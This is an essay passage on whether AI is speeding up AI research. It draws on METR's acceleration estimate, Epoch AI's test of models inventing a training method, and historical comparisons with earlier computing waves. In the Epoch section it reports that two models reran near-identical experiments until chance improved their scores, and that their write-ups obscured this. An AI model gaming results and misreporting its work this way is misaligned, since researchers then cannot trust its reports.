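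The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration would come from starting scores that were too low.

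*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and that it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

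This is strong evidence that AI research has not already run into severe diminishing returns, but it is less informative about what happens next. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

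Mowshowitz also points out that public models alone could fit another explanation, that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. He thinks including Anthropic's unreleased models makes this unlikely. The distinction matters because Gordon explained the productivity boom of 1995 to 2004 as a single reorganization whose effect on growth eventually ended. The effect of a one-time jump from adopting coding agents could end similarly, whereas self-improvement would keep speeding up progress.

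Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it, roughly, when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already reached this threshold. A few days later Anthropic agreed, but based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

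Cotra adds that a simple extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A doubling of speed shows that AI helps with research now, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will compound, because the next improvement in AI may help less.

#### Epoch AI's test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could make a discovery without human direction. The group gave 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and asked them to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. It compared their results with a method that people had recently published in a paper neither model had seen.

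Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting earlier techniques. The figure was 35 percent before adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable's method brought no real improvement. Both models had also rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups obscured this.

The training data of two newer models probably included the human method. One of them did better than Sol or Fable, but neither fully matched the published result. So the difficulty was partly in carrying out a known idea, not only in coming up with one.

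The test covered one invention and only a few models, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. A model might also fail to reproduce this method but discover another that is just as useful. The misleading write-ups are a problem even when a model succeeds, because researchers have to check every result. This need for checking is the same limit that He and colleagues found in software.

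#### Why both results can be true

METR measured how fast people and AI improved models together, and Epoch AI measured what AI could invent by itself. AI can greatly speed up a research team by writing code and running experiments, even if people still supply most of the important ideas.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while directing and reviewing Claude's work. The company cautions that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Bottlenecks could also help explain why models were improving only about twice as fast. If coding took half of a research team's time and became eight times as fast, the whole project would go

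1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8 times as fast

Infinitely fast coding would only double the speed of research, because coding takes up half the time. To go further, AI would have to take over more of the other half, which includes choosing what to study and judging the results. Epoch AI found AI weakest at those tasks, though new models could change this quickly.

Whether the loop speeds up also depends on how much harder further progress becomes. For comparison, Bloom and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over some 21 doublings, that works out to about 15 percent more research for each doubling than for the last. Better chips alone would have sped up progress only if each doubling had made a given research budget more than 15 percent more effective.

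Engineers used computers to design better computers, so chips had a feedback loop as well, but it was too weak to sustain progress without ever larger budgets. AI's loop could be much stronger because AI can do part of the researcher's job, while earlier computers mostly did calculations researchers asked for. But nobody has published a reliable estimate of how quickly discoveries in AI get harder to make. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, so a shortage of chips could slow them down even if AI supplied unlimited ideas.

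AI might differ from earlier waves of computing most clearly in AI research. There is less evidence that AI finds valuable new uses elsewhere in the economy. Even with better training methods, hospitals and retailers would still have to work out how to reorganize.

### How far the historical comparison can go

People who disagree about AI often cite the same history. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend largely on assumptions about how technology develops. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off. But he thinks new technologies replace old ones in a series of ever steeper S-curves, so overall progress keeps accelerating.

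Gordon and Kurzweil could both find support in the comparison table, Gordon in how often an existing use ran out and Kurzweil in how often a new one appeared. The table can't show which pattern will dominate.

There are also very few cases. Growth revived after each of the first three waves, but that could be chance, since a fair coin comes up heads three times in a row one time in eight. And the waves were hardly independent, because they relied on the same long fall in chip prices and most of the evidence comes from one country.

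The waves overlapped, too. In 2000, as Gordon noted, airlines, banks and insurers still did their heaviest computing on mainframes and often used personal computers just to reach the data. Crediting their later gains to only one of these machines would be arbitrary. Similarly, today's AI runs in data centers that grew out of cloud computing, and people reach it through phones and web browsers they already had.

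Economists also drew the boundaries after seeing the results, treating 1995 and 2004 as turning points because productivity growth changed in those years. For the latest revival, the choice of starting date affects how large a role AI could have played. Bontadini and colleagues date the revival from 2017, several years before ChatGPT, which makes AI look like a late addition to a software boom. Syverson sees sustained faster growth only since mid-2022, in which case AI could have contributed from early on.

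Counting new uses only after they succeed makes the past look more encouraging than it was, because new uses will always seem to arrive. Databases count as a renewal of the mainframe wave because people found them useful, but the table omits the "total management information system" that enthusiasts promised in the 1960s.

Extrapolating a trend can be just as misleading. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. As Fisher and Severini recount, he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

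The timing of a judgment also matters. Solow in 1987 and Gordon in 2000 both described the available productivity data fairly accurately, but the data changed within about ten years. AI has been in wide use only since ChatGPT's release four years ago. Four years after the first Univac, hardly any of IBM's large business computers were doing useful work. AI is much further along, so the two stages are only roughly comparable.
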